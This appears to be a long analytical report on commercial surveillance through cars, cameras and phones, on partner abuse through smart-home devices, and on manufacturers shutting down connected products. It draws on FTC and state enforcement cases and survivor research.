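The car maker General Motors (GM) ran a programme called Smart Driver from 2016 to 2024 and presented it as a way for people to improve their driving. Drivers who joined could end up paying more for insurance. The path from the brake pedal to the premium, as the FTC alleged it and The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info* describes it, had six steps:

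1. A driver brakes hard. GM receives a record of it through OnStar, its connected-car service, together with a number identifying the trip.
2. GM links the record to the car's identification number and to the customer's name and address.
3. GM sells the record to a data broker, a company that trades in personal information. It supplied Verisk from December 2016 and LexisNexis Risk Solutions from almost three years later.
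4. The broker uses the car's number to file the event in a report on the individual customer. A report typically covers six months of driving.
5. An insurer buys the report.
6. The insurer raises the premium, refuses cover or cancels the policy. Many drivers learned only then that anyone had been keeping a record.

The least certain part of the case is how much one hard brake adds to a premium, since the public accounts give no formula. Volvoikar (2026) mentions a driver whose premium rose by 80 per cent after GM had shared 603 items about her driving, but premiums also rise for other reasons. The record also doesn't show why a driver braked. A driver who stops for a child in the road produces the same entry as one who brakes hard after following too closely.

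GM also collected the precise location of 9 million people, as often as every three seconds, and sold location data to other companies. The states allege that it mistakenly told more than 370,000 customers it was not monitoring them (Smalley, 2026, *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data*). When GM discovered the mistake, it quietly removed them from the programme but left their records with the brokers and insurers. The FTC published one customer's complaint to GM: "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

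Authorities acted in stages, after *The New York Times* exposed the sales in 2024:

| Authority | Outcome for GM |
|---|---|
| FTC, final order of January 2026 | Five-year ban on giving driving and location data to consumer reporting agencies; 20 years of duties on consent, access and deletion |
| California, May 2026 | $12.75 million, subject to court approval |
| 35 states and the District of Columbia, October 2026 | $220 million; limits on the data GM collects; express consent |
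| Texas, suit of 2024 | Still pending in October 2026; the state seeks up to $10,000 per offence |

GM earned about $20 million nationwide from the sales, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney, whose office says they began in 2020. The FTC says they began in 2016, so the true total may be higher. Divided among 9 million people, $20 million is a little more than two dollars each, and a single premium increase can easily exceed that. Before October 2026, GM had agreed to pay less in penalties than it had reportedly earned. Its agreement with the states that month, a decade after the first sale, raised the total penalties to more than eleven times those earnings.

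### Cameras, speakers and phones

The FTC brought two cases against Amazon in May 2023, over its Ring cameras and its Alexa voice assistant, and one in December 2024 against the location-data broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel:

| | Ring | Alexa | Gravy Analytics and Venntel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company collected | Video from in and around homes | Children's voice recordings | Phone locations |
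| How many people | Intruders broke into about 55,000 American customers' accounts | More than 800,000 children had their own profiles | About a billion devices a day |
| Who received it | Employees, contractors and intruders | Amazon, which used recordings to improve its software | Businesses and government agencies |
| Harm alleged | An employee watched women in private rooms; intruders threatened people through the cameras | Amazon kept data that parents had asked it to delete | Buyers could follow people to clinics and places of worship |
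| Penalty | $5.8 million | $25 million | No fine; a ban on most sales of sensitive location data |

In 2026 Roku, which makes software and devices for streaming television, settled a Florida suit alleging that it had illegally collected and sold children's data. It agreed to spend about $25 million on parental controls and child privacy, according to Law360's *Fla., Roku Resolve Children's Data Privacy Suit*.

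Data brokers usually get phone locations through ordinary apps. When someone lets a weather app see their location, the app or an advertising system connected to it passes on the phone's position, the time and an identifying number. Even if the record doesn't include a name, anyone can identify the phone's owner by looking up the addresses where it spends its nights and its working days. In 2021 a senior official of the American Catholic bishops' conference resigned after *The Pillar*, a Catholic news site, used commercially available records to link his phone to a gay dating app.

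### Police at the companies' door

Police seldom need their own sensors because companies hold so many records. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. Agencies could still buy similar information from brokers without one. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of the department's agencies had broken privacy rules in buying and using such data.

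Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, has repeatedly changed how police can get video from its users. In 2022 Amazon told a senator that it had given police Ring footage 11 times that year without the owner's permission, in what it judged to be emergencies. In January 2024 Ring closed the tool police used to ask its users for video. It allowed such requests again in 2025 through Axon, a police equipment company. In early 2026 it cancelled a planned link with Flock Safety, which runs a large network of licence-plate readers.

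In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas sheriff's office had used a single search of Flock's network to check more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records published later showed that his deputies had opened a death investigation. Bohn and colleagues had feared police searches of many homes at once. They expected different sensors, but correctly predicted that a shared search tool would make mass searches easy.

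### Who watched, through what, and why

Weiser's list of likely abusers included officials and employers, but in the cases on record the watcher is nearly always a company. Criminals appear as intruders in Ring customers' accounts, while the state mostly buys from companies or makes requests to them. This fits Zittrain's argument that a government can reach millions of people through a few manufacturers. However, the cases exaggerate the role of companies, because consumer regulators sue businesses and have no power over intelligence services.

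The early forecasters were less accurate about the equipment. They pictured rooms full of sensors, badges and radio tags in clothes. The sensors instead came in phones, and in televisions and cars that people bought for other reasons. PARC's badge tracked people much as phones do now, but it reported to one employer in one building. An app can send the same information to companies its user has never heard of. Langheinrich's principle of locality, under which information stays where a device collected it, would have prevented much of this if manufacturers had adopted it.

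Predictions of the motives for surveillance improved after Weiser, who gave little thought to profit. The Zurich group's talking doll of 2003 resembles a television that reports what its owner watches. In SWAMI's story about a data-trading company, the danger came from thieving employees rather than from the trade itself. The FTC's staff warned about insurance almost two years before GM first sold data to Verisk.

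Commercial surveillance therefore counts as foreseen. The resale market was foreseen only in part, because the forecasters described the buyers better than how the data would reach them. In the Zurich group's example of monitored driving, drivers know that the insurer is watching and pay more if they refuse. GM's customers were not given that choice, because GM promised not to give insurers their data without consent and then sold it secretly. Requiring insurers to offer an affordable policy without monitoring would have addressed the concern raised in 2003, but it would not have prevented a secret sale. The sample also contains no clear account of a manufacturer selling hardware at a loss and profiting from the audience.

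### Encryption and consent

Encryption, Weiser's main remedy, would have changed little in these cases. GM could have encrypted every message from the car and still sold the contents, because GM was the intended recipient. Ring's intruders mostly logged in with customers' passwords, many of them stolen from other services or guessed, and its employees had permission to look. Encryption protects people from a company only if the company can't read the data either. In December 2023 Google announced that it would keep users' location histories on their own phones and encrypt the backups. As it made the change, it gradually lost the ability to use those histories to answer police requests for the phones near a crime scene. This supports Weiser's faith in engineering, but only where the company is willing to give up the data.

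Informed consent has a worse record. Anyone who accepted the safety notification feature on GM's screen also joined Smart Driver. GM told customers who declined the OnStar terms that they would lose automatic crash response and emergency services. Most people joined at the dealership while buying a car, and salespeople received bonuses for signing them up. These customers had all agreed in some sense, but agreement is weak evidence of informed consent when the seller designs the question.

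Televisions present a similar problem after the sale. *Watching TV with the Second-Party* (2024) lists at least seven settings that researchers had to change to opt out on an LG set, including separate agreements on viewing and voice information. Wood's tests found that refusing stopped ACR where the testers could clearly identify its traffic, though owners sometimes lost other features. But TechRadar's *Smart TVs study suggests opting out of data tracking doesn't always work* reports that American researchers found platforms on which tracking continued. The two results may come from different sets, and owners have no practical way to tell which kind they have.

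Even full consent from the buyer would not cover other people who use the product. A guest may connect a laptop to the television, and a son may borrow his mother's car and have his hard braking recorded under her name. Langheinrich saw this problem with passers-by in a street, but it also applies to products with a single registered owner.

A limit on what companies may do with data worked better in one case. California forbids insurers to set premiums by driving behaviour. GM still sold the data of hundreds of thousands of Californians, but insurers there allegedly did not use the brokers' products, which probably spared those drivers the increases seen elsewhere, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Unpacking California's Record CCPA Settlement With GM Over Connected Vehicle Data Sales* (2026). Michigan has no such ban (Michigan Public, *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for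 five years*, 2026). The Californian rule protected people who had never read a privacy policy, but it didn't stop the sale, so it did nothing for anyone who objected to a stranger knowing where they drove. SWAMI deserves some credit, because it had recommended outright prohibitions as well as openness.

### Were the fears overstated?

There is a serious case in defense of this monitoring. OnStar can help drivers in an emergency. Insurers such as Allstate, Progressive and Geico say that monitoring rewards good driving with lower premiums, according to Claims Journal's *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (2026). If so, a careful young driver whom an insurer would otherwise judge by age may gain at a reckless driver's expense. Television buyers get a cheaper set, and Wood accepts that some of them would think the exchange fair. Nearly three-quarters of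 American households have a television with automatic content recognition (ACR), by Texas's figures, and buyers have not returned to ordinary sets in large numbers. Warrants and laws like California's restrain some of the worst uses, and nothing in these cases resembles the totalitarianism that Weiser imagined.

The argument from benefits is stronger than the argument from adoption. Buying a television does not show that someone accepts tracking they don't know about, and GM's customers complained when they found out. Insurers that openly ask drivers to install trackers usually offer a discount, which suggests that many people would rather not give the data away for nothing. Samsung's new consent screens could provide better evidence if the company published how many Texans agree when asked clearly. The absence of totalitarianism is also weak reassurance, because these are American cases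 and a government determined to abuse such records would be unlikely to let a regulator publish the details.

More generally, enforcement records are limited to what somebody caught. GM sold driving data for about eight years before reporters exposed it, and other car makers collect similar data. Even a long investigation may not establish how the data was later used. California's attorney general said it was unclear whether other companies had used GM's location data to estimate what people would pay for goods, according to Kiowa County Press' *GM just paid a record penalty for breaking California privacy law*. Consumer regulators also rarely learn of spying by a partner who knows the password.

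The law also affects which cases are brought. Many of these suits rest on deception, such as a vague label, a broken promise or a notice that nobody could understand, so their number reflects how often companies were caught misleading people rather than how much they watch them. A car maker that openly sells driving records, and gets customers' clear, signed consent first, may never appear in the enforcement files, even if those customers' insurance premiums rise as much as those of drivers who were misled.

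## Interviews and clinics on abuse through household devices

When a man watches his wife through the family's doorbell camera, the camera company has not broken any promise, and the man may be its customer. Consumer regulators therefore seldom hear of such cases. Most of the evidence comes from survivors of partner violence and the professionals who support them. Their accounts make this the best-documented form of authorised misuse, meaning harm done by someone with legitimate access.

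### How abusers get in

For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues held focus groups in New York with 39 survivors, all women, and interviewed 50 professionals, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victim's phone or other device, and 27 described abusers who controlled her accounts, often through a family phone plan. Many victims had shared their passwords as a sign of trust while the relationship was still good, and others gave them up under threat.

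Hardly any of this took technical skill. Freed and colleagues coined the term "UI-bound adversary" for an attacker who logs in normally and uses only the buttons and menus that every user sees. Such an attacker finds a partner by opening the service for finding a lost phone. The researchers heard 47 accounts of abusers who used location services. A 2017 paper by much the same team drew on part of the same data, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

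The Cornell researchers then began examining survivors' devices. *Is my phone hacked?* (Freed, Havron and colleagues, 2019) describes 33 consultations with 31 survivors. Consultants asked what worried each client, checked accounts for unfamiliar logins and scanned phones for spyware. They found weaknesses for 14 of the 31 clients, including eight whose passwords the abuser knew or could guess. The scans found 50 apps that someone could use for spying, but clients recognised and wanted all except one, which turned a phone into a home surveillance camera. In most cases the consultants could not prove that the abuser had exploited a weakness. Only three of the 77 devices clients brought in were smart speakers, so the results are mainly about phones and accounts.

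### Cameras, thermostats and locks

For household devices, the most detailed evidence comes from Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*. They interviewed three survivors and 17 advocates, people who support survivors professionally or as volunteers, mostly in the American Midwest. The participants described 39 instances of abuse:

| What abusers did | Participants who mentioned it |
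|---|---|
| Hid trackers in cars, bags or toys | 14 |
| Hid cameras in the home | 13 |
| Spied through cameras, doorbells or baby monitors that the survivor knew about | 11 |
| Disturbed the home through heating, lights, televisions or speakers | 7 |
| Followed movements through the records of alarms, garage doors or lights | 5 |
| Kept access to cameras after moving out | 4 |
| Cut off access to devices, the internet or the house | 2 |

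The list behind the figure for heating and lights includes one advocate twice, so the true number may be six.

Living with a victim makes it easy to plant a hidden tracker or camera, although doing so is not strictly authorised misuse. These devices are also easy to buy. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) cites a survey of online retailers that found over 2,000 devices suitable for spying on a partner, many of them advertised for that purpose.

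The other rows mostly involve ordinary products working as their makers intended. In one case, an abuser kept a survivor awake by flickering the lights and raised the energy bill by changing the temperature. Another changed the code on a shared smart lock and locked the survivor out. *Abuse Vectors* (2023), from largely the same researchers, sorts such cases into four patterns: covert spying, unauthorised access, repurposing and intended use. Manufacturers will find intended use the hardest to prevent, because there is no fault to repair.

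For *I feel like we're really behind the game*, Tanczer, Parkin and López-Neira interviewed 34 people from British support organisations and public services between 2018 and 2020. The interviewees described abuse through cameras, doorbells, speakers and baby monitors. They also described abusers who then denied that anything had happened, which made victims doubt their own judgement. In the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Edge Technologies*, Tanczer warns of abuse outside couples too, saying that relatives, nurses and doctors could abuse people through the devices that families install for dementia patients.

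### One doorbell, step by step

One survivor interviewed by Stephenson and colleagues had shared a house full of connected devices with an abusive partner. Put in a plausible order, the events ran as follows:

1. The survivor's Amazon account is connected to all the household devices, but the Ring doorbell is also tied to the partner's Ring account.
2. He says he can't see the doorbell's camera on his phone, and the survivor believes him.
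3. The survivor searches the settings and finds his phone on the list of authorised devices.
4. This proves that he has access but not that he has been watching. The doorbell logs live viewing without naming the viewer, and any user can delete an entry.
5. Getting rid of the devices seems pointless, because he would buy new ones and leave the family shorter of money.
6. The couple separate and he moves out, but his access remains.
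7. The survivor asks Amazon to remove him. Amazon replies that it can't unlink the doorbell without the password to his Ring account. Even the ownership of the light bulbs turns out to be a matter for the divorce court.
8. A friend spends a couple of hours changing the Wi-Fi password and reconnecting everything.

Requiring the account holder's password to unlink a doorbell is a sensible protection against thieves. In this case the safeguard worked as designed, but the account holder was a man who had left, and the survivor who still lived there could not unlink the doorbell without his password. When the survivor asked a police officer for help, the officer replied, "You probably know more about this than I do."

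Even the last step, cutting off the abuser's access, carried a risk. When a stranger breaks into a device, the usual advice is to change the password at once, because the stranger loses access and will probably look for another victim. An abusive partner who loses the camera feed realizes that the survivor has found out, and knows where to find them. In the New York clinic, Freed and colleagues warned that an abuser who suddenly loses access may turn to physical violence. Privacy International's *Internet of Things provides new vector for domestic abuse* gives the same warning about uninstalling devices.

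The clinic therefore encouraged clients to make a safety plan with a specialist before changing anything. For the doorbell, the plan would start with the fact that the partner would notice the camera had gone offline. It would then consider what he would lose, such as knowing when the family comes and goes, and how he was likely to react. Stephenson and colleagues do not report that he retaliated. Some survivors decide it is safest to leave a device running and watch what they say near it. One client in New York instead chose to change every password, and to call the police if her abuser did anything.

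### Location tags

Bluetooth tags for finding lost keys are small, cheap and easy to hide in a car. They have no satellite receiver and rely on passing phones to report their location. *I Tag, You Tag, Everybody Tags!* (2023) tested how well the tags can track a person. In those experiments, Apple's and Samsung's tags could locate half of a person's movements to within 10 metres, with a delay of one hour. Following someone live was less practical, because it usually took at least ten minutes to get within 100 metres.

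The delay gives a survivor limited protection, because an abuser can still find a new home or workplace from a location that is an hour old. Finding the device doesn't always end the stalking, either. In one case that an advocate described to Stephenson and colleagues, the police removed a tracker from a woman's car and a new one appeared days later. She found more than ten over several months.

### How common it is

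These studies show how the abuse works but can't establish how common it is. Stephenson and colleagues had difficulty finding people who had encountered it, even when looking specifically for them, and consider it less common so far than abuse through phones and accounts. People who still live with their abuser have the fewest ways to respond, and there is the least evidence about them because almost all the survivors in the New York studies had already left.

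Some larger figures measure other things. According to a survey that the US National Network to End Domestic Violence conducted and quotes in a newsletter, 97 per cent of victim service programmes had clients who reported abuse through technology. A programme may need only one such client to count towards that figure. If a programme sees 200 clients a year and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting such abuse, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98 per cent. A figure of 97 per cent is therefore compatible with a rate of one client in fifty.

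The true rate among survivors is probably much higher. Ramjit, Dolci and colleagues (2024) cite a 2020 journal article in which more than 60 per cent of survivors reported abuse through technology, but this includes threatening text messages as well as abuse through devices such as thermostats. The newest British figure, from NO MORE's *Lessons from the Frontline*, is a 78 per cent rise in referrals to the specialist technology team at the charity Refuge between the financial years 2024/25 and 2025/26. The rise could reflect more abuse, better awareness or a larger team.

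*Characterizing Everyday Misuse of Smart Home Devices* (2023) comes closer to measuring prevalence because it surveyed the wider public. It collected experiences from 100 people, then surveyed 483 more to estimate how common those experiences were. Forty-three per cent of participants had experienced someone using a smart device without permission, and at least 19 per cent had experienced use that caused harm. The 19 per cent figure does not measure partner abuse, because those responsible included friends and relatives as well as partners, and the harm did not have to be severe. The results do suggest that misuse by people the owner knows is an ordinary risk of having such devices.

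### An attacker with the password

Security researchers long overlooked abuse through household devices. In *Safe at Home*, Slupska (2019) reviewed forty papers on smart home security and found almost no mention of partner violence among the threats they considered. A later presentation, *Security Through Care* (2021), counts the threats the papers named. Eavesdropping appears 14 times, and replay attacks, in which someone records a valid signal and sends it again, appear 10 times. Insider attacks appear three times, or five if a separate entry for "privileged" insiders is included.

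Alice Hutchings, a Cambridge researcher, explains the omission in *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox*. Computer security developed to keep unauthorised people out of systems, and encryption, firewalls and passwords all rest on the assumption that the attacker and the user are different people. In an abusive home, the attacker may be the administrator, who can add users, read logs and change settings. Scanning for malicious software doesn't help, because a parent checking that a child has reached school and a man tracking his partner use the same feature in the same way.

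Stajano and Anderson's rule that a device should obey a single owner also fails when that owner is the abuser. Freed and colleagues' work suggests that another reason researchers neglected this abuse is that attacks such as guessing a child's birthday are too simple to interest someone who probably wants to publish something new.

A threat model lists who might attack something and how. Slupska and Tanczer (2021), in *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence*, drew one up for a smart lock and considered the risks to people rather than to the system. They found that apparently neutral design decisions could help one partner control the other. Turk and Hutchings (2025), in *Spy-oT*, studied how people learn to misuse household devices and proposed a "functionality-enabled" attacker, who needs only the product's own features. *A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of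 Things Devices* (2025) covers partner abuse alongside fraud and blackmail.

### How near the forecasts came

The sampled forecasts came closest to predicting this kind of abuse when they discussed surveillance. Bohn and colleagues' "social borders" and SWAMI's family scenes both describe relatives who intrude on one another through shared systems, but none of the victims has to fear the person watching. A designer who heeded these warnings might have given each family member a private folder and still left one adult in charge of the whole system. Surveillance by a partner therefore counts as partly foreseen.

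None of the main warnings in the sample covers someone using the heating, lights or locks to frighten a partner. The Swiss team described a burglar and the FTC staff described an intruder, both of them outsiders. The American intelligence analysts described misuse by people with authorised access, but in hospitals and care homes. Control of a partner through household devices therefore counts as missed, although one of the longer documents may contain a passing remark that would change that verdict.

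Forecasters could have learned more by asking advocates and survivors. Freed and colleagues note that advocates had long recognised the threat of abusers using technology, and that researchers had interviewed ten women in a shelter about it by 2011. The FTC held its workshop two years later. The interviews were largely about phones, but anyone who knew how abusers used a shared phone could have guessed how they would use a shared thermostat.

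### Remedies

Apple's tracking tags came with alerts for people who might be carrying someone else's tag, but only iPhone users received the alerts automatically. In *AirGuard*, Heinrich, Bittner and Hollick (2022) judged Apple's Android app inadequate and released their own, which tens of thousands of people used. According to Hutchings, people once had to guess which brand of tag was following them, download the matching app and often scan by hand in several places. Manufacturers have since improved the alerts. The alerts' effect on stalking is harder to judge than their ability to detect a tag, because an alert can't stop an abuser from planting another device.

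The US Safe Connections Act of 2022 makes it easier for survivors to leave a phone plan that they share with an abuser. This addresses one of the most common routes of abuse in the New York interviews, but it would not have ended the partner's access to the doorbell. Stephenson and colleagues found that a restraining order may require an abuser to leave the house without requiring him to give up access to its devices. Courts can sometimes fill this gap. At one hearing, a judge asked an abuser for the code to a thermostat, and the survivor regained control of the heating. In another case, prosecutors charged a man who had used the family's Alexa account after a court barred him from the home.

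Much of the design guidance for manufacturers is to expect abuse. Freed and colleagues want designers to look at each feature from an abuser's point of view before release. Australia's online safety regulator warns in *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* that smart devices let perpetrators harass people from a distance. Stephenson and colleagues propose logs that name each user and that nobody can delete. Such a log would have shown whether the partner was watching the doorbell, but it would also give an abuser a better record of everyone else. Five participants in the Stephenson study had already seen abusers use such records.

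They also suggest that everyone who lives in a home should be able to control its devices, and that people who move out should lose access. This rule would have solved the doorbell case without a call to Amazon. It may conflict with the law on who owns the device, and it needs exceptions for guests and children. The manufacturer would also need to know who lives in the house, and whoever installed the system would most likely enter that information.

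## Product shutdowns, support periods and lock-in

A household can lose control of its devices without any burglar or abusive partner, because the manufacturer stops running the servers they depend on. Often the company has broken no law. People who complain that companies "kill" products may mean any of four losses:

- *Server closure*: the device relies on the manufacturer's computers and loses some or all of its functions when the company switches them off.
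- *End of security updates*: the device still works, but nobody repairs newly discovered flaws.
- *New fees*: the company starts charging for features that came with the product.
- *Incompatibility*: the device doesn't work with other companies' products.

Shutting down a server mainly hurts the device's owner. Missing updates can also hurt strangers if the device ends up in a botnet. Incompatibility does little harm by itself, but it is a major cause of lock-in. It makes the other losses more expensive because an owner who wants to replace one device may have to replace them all.

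### What buyers can find out

Few buyers can tell how long a connected product will last. For *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), FTC staff acted as shoppers for 184 products in 64 categories, from light bulbs to hearing aids. For each product, they spent up to three minutes on the manufacturer's product page and up to three more on a Google search.

On 163 of the 184 product pages, or 89 per cent, the staff found no support period or end date. Searching Google, they found the information for 43 of those products, in 30 cases elsewhere on the manufacturer's website. They found nothing for the other 120, or 65 per cent of all the products. Two product pages promised "lifetime" support, but the manufacturers' help pages gave an end date of 2028 for one device and showed that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021.

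The FTC staff took most of the products from lists of recommended models, so the results may make obscure brands look better than they are. But they didn't read manuals or contracts, where some companies may state the support period. They warned that not disclosing it could, depending on the facts, break warranty law or the ban on deceptive and unfair practices.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, found that only three of 21 large appliance brands tell customers how long they guarantee software updates. GE guarantees updates to its connected ovens for two years from purchase or five years from the model's launch, whichever is longer, but consumers expect a large appliance to last 12 years on average.

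The consumer group US PIRG keeps an online "Electronic Waste Graveyard" of discontinued products. Hackaday's *Electronic Waste Graveyard Immortalizes Dead Electronics* (2026) mentions two that lasted about a year and a half, the Juicero juice press and Logitech's Harmony Express remote control. The group's estimate of the resulting waste rose from 130 million pounds in 2025 to 1.7 billion in July 2026, but up to 1.6 billion of that came from computers that can't run Windows 11, according to The Colorado Sun (2026), so the increase doesn't show that household devices are dying faster. The list also can't give a failure rate, because it leaves out products that companies still support.

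### Four shutdowns

Revolv sold a $299 hub that let people use one app to control lights, locks and thermostats from many companies. The hub came with a "lifetime subscription", according to perzanow.ski's *FTC's Revolv investigation*. Nest, Google's smart-home company, bought Revolv in October 2014 and stopped selling the hub. In late February 2016, Nest announced that the hub and app would stop working on 15 May. Fortune (2016) reports that few people noticed until an owner, Arlo Gilbert, attacked the decision online on 4 April. Nest at first offered to discuss compensation case by case, but soon gave full refunds.

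The FTC investigated Nest's shutdown of the Revolv hubs. Its closing letter (FTC, 2016) dates the shutdown to 19 June and explains the staff's concern that reasonable buyers would not expect a company to make their hubs unusable. The staff still recommended no action, partly because Revolv had sold a limited number of hubs (the letter gives no figure) and partly because Nest was refunding the full price. They did not decide whether Nest had broken the law.

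Insteon, a Californian company that sold light switches, garage-door openers and other devices that used its own type of radio, gave its customers no warning. On 15 April 2022 they found that the app was down and their hubs could no longer reach the company's servers. Rogerson (2022), in *Insteon shuts down leaving smart home users stranded*, reports that Insteon had been in financial difficulty and a sale it expected in March had fallen through. According to Stacey on IoT, a news site about connected devices, its parent company had transferred its assets to a separate company for sale on 22 March, and businesses with claims received a letter dated 12 April. Customers received an e-mail about a week after their hubs failed. Money from any sale was to go to creditors, and customers received no refund offer like Nest's.

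On 7 June the hubs started working again. Ken Fairbanks, a former employee, was buying the business with other investors and had paid some of the old company's debts to get the servers running before the sale closed. He couldn't warn customers because he had no list of them. Stacey on IoT reports that he still couldn't find one afterwards, so nobody can say how many households the shutdown affected.

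Since the rescue, the company has charged $39.95 a year for app control and connections to the Alexa and Google voice assistants. One customer, Stuart Mathews, paid gladly because moving his system to another service would have taken him hours. Another thought the fee might be too low to keep the company in business. Both reactions are reasonable, since the hub did much less without the subscription, but customers were paying for functions that had once come with the equipment.

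The older Nest thermostats lasted much longer. On 25 October 2025, Google ended support for models released in 2011, 2012 and, in Europe, 2014. Owners can still set the temperature on the thermostat itself, and existing schedules still run, but they can no longer control it from a phone. Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)* also lists the loss of an emergency shut-off that worked with the company's Nest Protect alarms.

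Google blamed the early hardware, which it said had become increasingly difficult to update. It offered eligible American owners the newest model for about $150 instead of $280, and gave a similar discount in Canada. Google Nest announced that it would launch no more thermostats in Europe, and that Europeans could instead buy one from another company, Tado, at half price.

George Tsourdinis, who bought a Nest thermostat in 2011, sued in March 2026 (*Tsourdinis v. Alphabet*). He alleges that Google gave no refunds and broke a 2012 promise that existing thermostats would keep improving. He estimates that the shutdown affected "at least thousands" of people, which is a minimum for a class action rather than a count. His case may be hard to win because the connected features worked for 14 years.

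On 31 January 2026 Belkin closed the app and cloud service for 27 models of its Wemo smart home products. It said in *Wemo Support Ending* (2026) that it needed to move resources to other products. The Wemo range included plugs, switches, heaters, a coffee maker and a baby monitor. *Belkin Is on a Mission to Fix WeMo's Buggy Smart Home Software* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported 1.5 million Wemo products in use in November 2015, but that figure is too old to show how many households the shutdown affected.

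Eight of the 27 models could keep working through HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices, if their owners had set this up before the deadline. Belkin also ended new set-up, so a household may lose these devices too if it has to configure them again. Belkin gave households without Apple equipment no way to keep any of the 27 models connected.

Belkin offered refunds only for products under warranty. Its list of last sale dates and warranty periods suggests that this covered two models at most, both plugs last sold in 2023 with three-year warranties, though shops may have sold old stock of other models later. Belkin told everyone else to use HomeKit where possible or take the device to a recycling centre.

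### The price of leaving

An invented household illustrates lock-in. It has a $100 hub and nine switches and plugs at $40 each, all from one company. Replacing a device takes half an hour, and connecting an existing one to a new hub takes ten minutes. The household values its time at $20 an hour. It can sell its old equipment for a quarter of the original price while the company is running, and for nothing once the company closes. New equipment costs the same as the old.

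| What happens | New equipment | Time | Resale | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household leaves; devices need this company's hub | $460 | $100 | −$115 | $445 |
| Company closes; devices need this company's hub | $460 | $100 | $0 | $560 |
| Household leaves; devices work with any hub | $100 | $40 | −$25 | $115 |
| Company closes; devices work with any hub | $100 | $40 | $0 | $140 |

Now suppose the company stays open but starts charging for its app, and a replacement system would last five years without a fee. If the household's devices work only with this company's hub, switching costs $445, or $89 a year, so paying any smaller annual fee saves money. If the devices work with any hub, switching costs only $23 a year. A household facing a fee like Insteon's $39.95 would therefore pay it if its devices were locked to the hub and switch if they weren't.

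The household might also do without the connection if the switches still work by hand. Consumer Reports cites an estimate by the research firm Parks Associates that connected products cost 44 per cent more on average than similar unconnected ones. At that rate, a $40 switch would have cost about $28 without the connection, so the household paid about $110 extra for its nine devices, plus $100 for a hub that no longer does anything.

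### What the forecasters expected

The Swiss team's warning of "virtual wear-out", that owners would scrap working household goods as early as they scrap computers, was nearly right. GE provides software support for two to five years, which is 17 to 42 per cent of the 12 years that people expect an appliance to last. That falls within the range of 10 to 50 per cent that the team gave for information technology. The comparison is loose, since an oven can still cook without updates, but the team correctly foresaw the mismatch between software support and appliance life.

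It was less accurate about the cause. Google said the thermostats' hardware was too old for new software, which resembles the Swiss team's example of a refrigerator that couldn't use a new network protocol. But Insteon ran out of money to operate its servers, and Belkin chose to spend its money elsewhere. A common standard would address incompatible protocols, but it might not protect owners whose devices still needed the manufacturer's server.

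The Swiss assessment also removed much of the forecast's meaning. Hilty and colleagues merged virtual wear-out with scarce material use and disposal problems, then scored the three together. The merged entry is blank under voluntariness, although an owner whose thermostat loses its app has no choice. The final results present the risk as environmental damage, so a reader would have learned about the waste but not about the harm to the buyer.

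The team's warning that private standards would restrict consumers' freedom of choice was more accurate, so incompatibility counts as a foreseen harm. Insteon's radios show how a private standard can tie customers to one supplier even in a market with plenty of competitors.

Zittrain's warning about changes of business model covers new fees. He also expected services to go offline suddenly. In May 2026, Amazon cut off 13 Kindle models from its online store, according to campaigners quoted by The Colorado Sun. This came close to the unreadable electronic book that Bohn and colleagues had imagined.

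These writers mostly imagined a company using its power over a product. They said little about a company that sells a device once, pays for its server every month and eventually can't or won't keep paying. Server closure was therefore partly foreseen. The two cases need different precautions, because a law against abusing control doesn't help customers of a company that no longer exists.

The rest of the sample contains little about these problems. Weiser, Bellotti and Sellen, and the American intelligence analysts did not include them among their main warnings. The closest examples are SWAMI's example of an outdated health monitor that an insurer had refused to replace, and the Pew respondents' fear of systems that nobody could repair. The FTC's staff discussed the end of security updates clearly, but only in 2015, when many of the products were already on sale.

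Product shutdowns were probably neglected partly because they are harder to demonstrate than attacks. Security researchers know how to study an attacker, and a single demonstration can prove the danger, but nobody can demonstrate in a laboratory that a company will later cut a product's budget. The problem also didn't show up in the prototypes at PARC and EuroPARC, because the employer paid for the network and the staff had not bought the equipment.

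Each loss is also small. A few hundred dollars is rarely worth a lawsuit, and Tsourdinis's lawyers use this point to justify suing on behalf of a whole class. The damage also comes years after the purchase, when the warranty has usually expired and the product may just seem old. Even the people affected by the Revolv shutdown were slow to object. Forecasters who concentrated on crime and espionage would have had little reason to ask what happens when a product stops making money.

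### The manufacturers' case

A company that is paid only once for a device can't run its server forever. Insteon's equipment sales didn't support the business, so its new owner introduced a subscription to cover running costs. Consumer Reports' *Your Smart Devices Don't Have to Die Young* describes a similar problem at iRobot, the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners, where customers feared that their robots would lose functions when the company ran short of money.

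Products can also lose features for reasons outside the manufacturer's control. CalChamber (2026), writing for a coalition of business groups, objected to a Californian proposal that would make car makers commit to a fixed support period at the time of sale. It argued that connected features depend on things such as how long telephone companies keep a network running. According to iFixit, which campaigns for repair, older Kindles lost their mobile connection when telephone companies closed their 3G networks.

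Security is another argument for retiring old devices. Consumer Reports cites an FBI warning from March 2026 about 20 router models that criminals were exploiting. Many of these models no longer received updates. Someone who keeps such a router online may save money while other people suffer the attacks. In that case, the manufacturer could protect them by disconnecting it.

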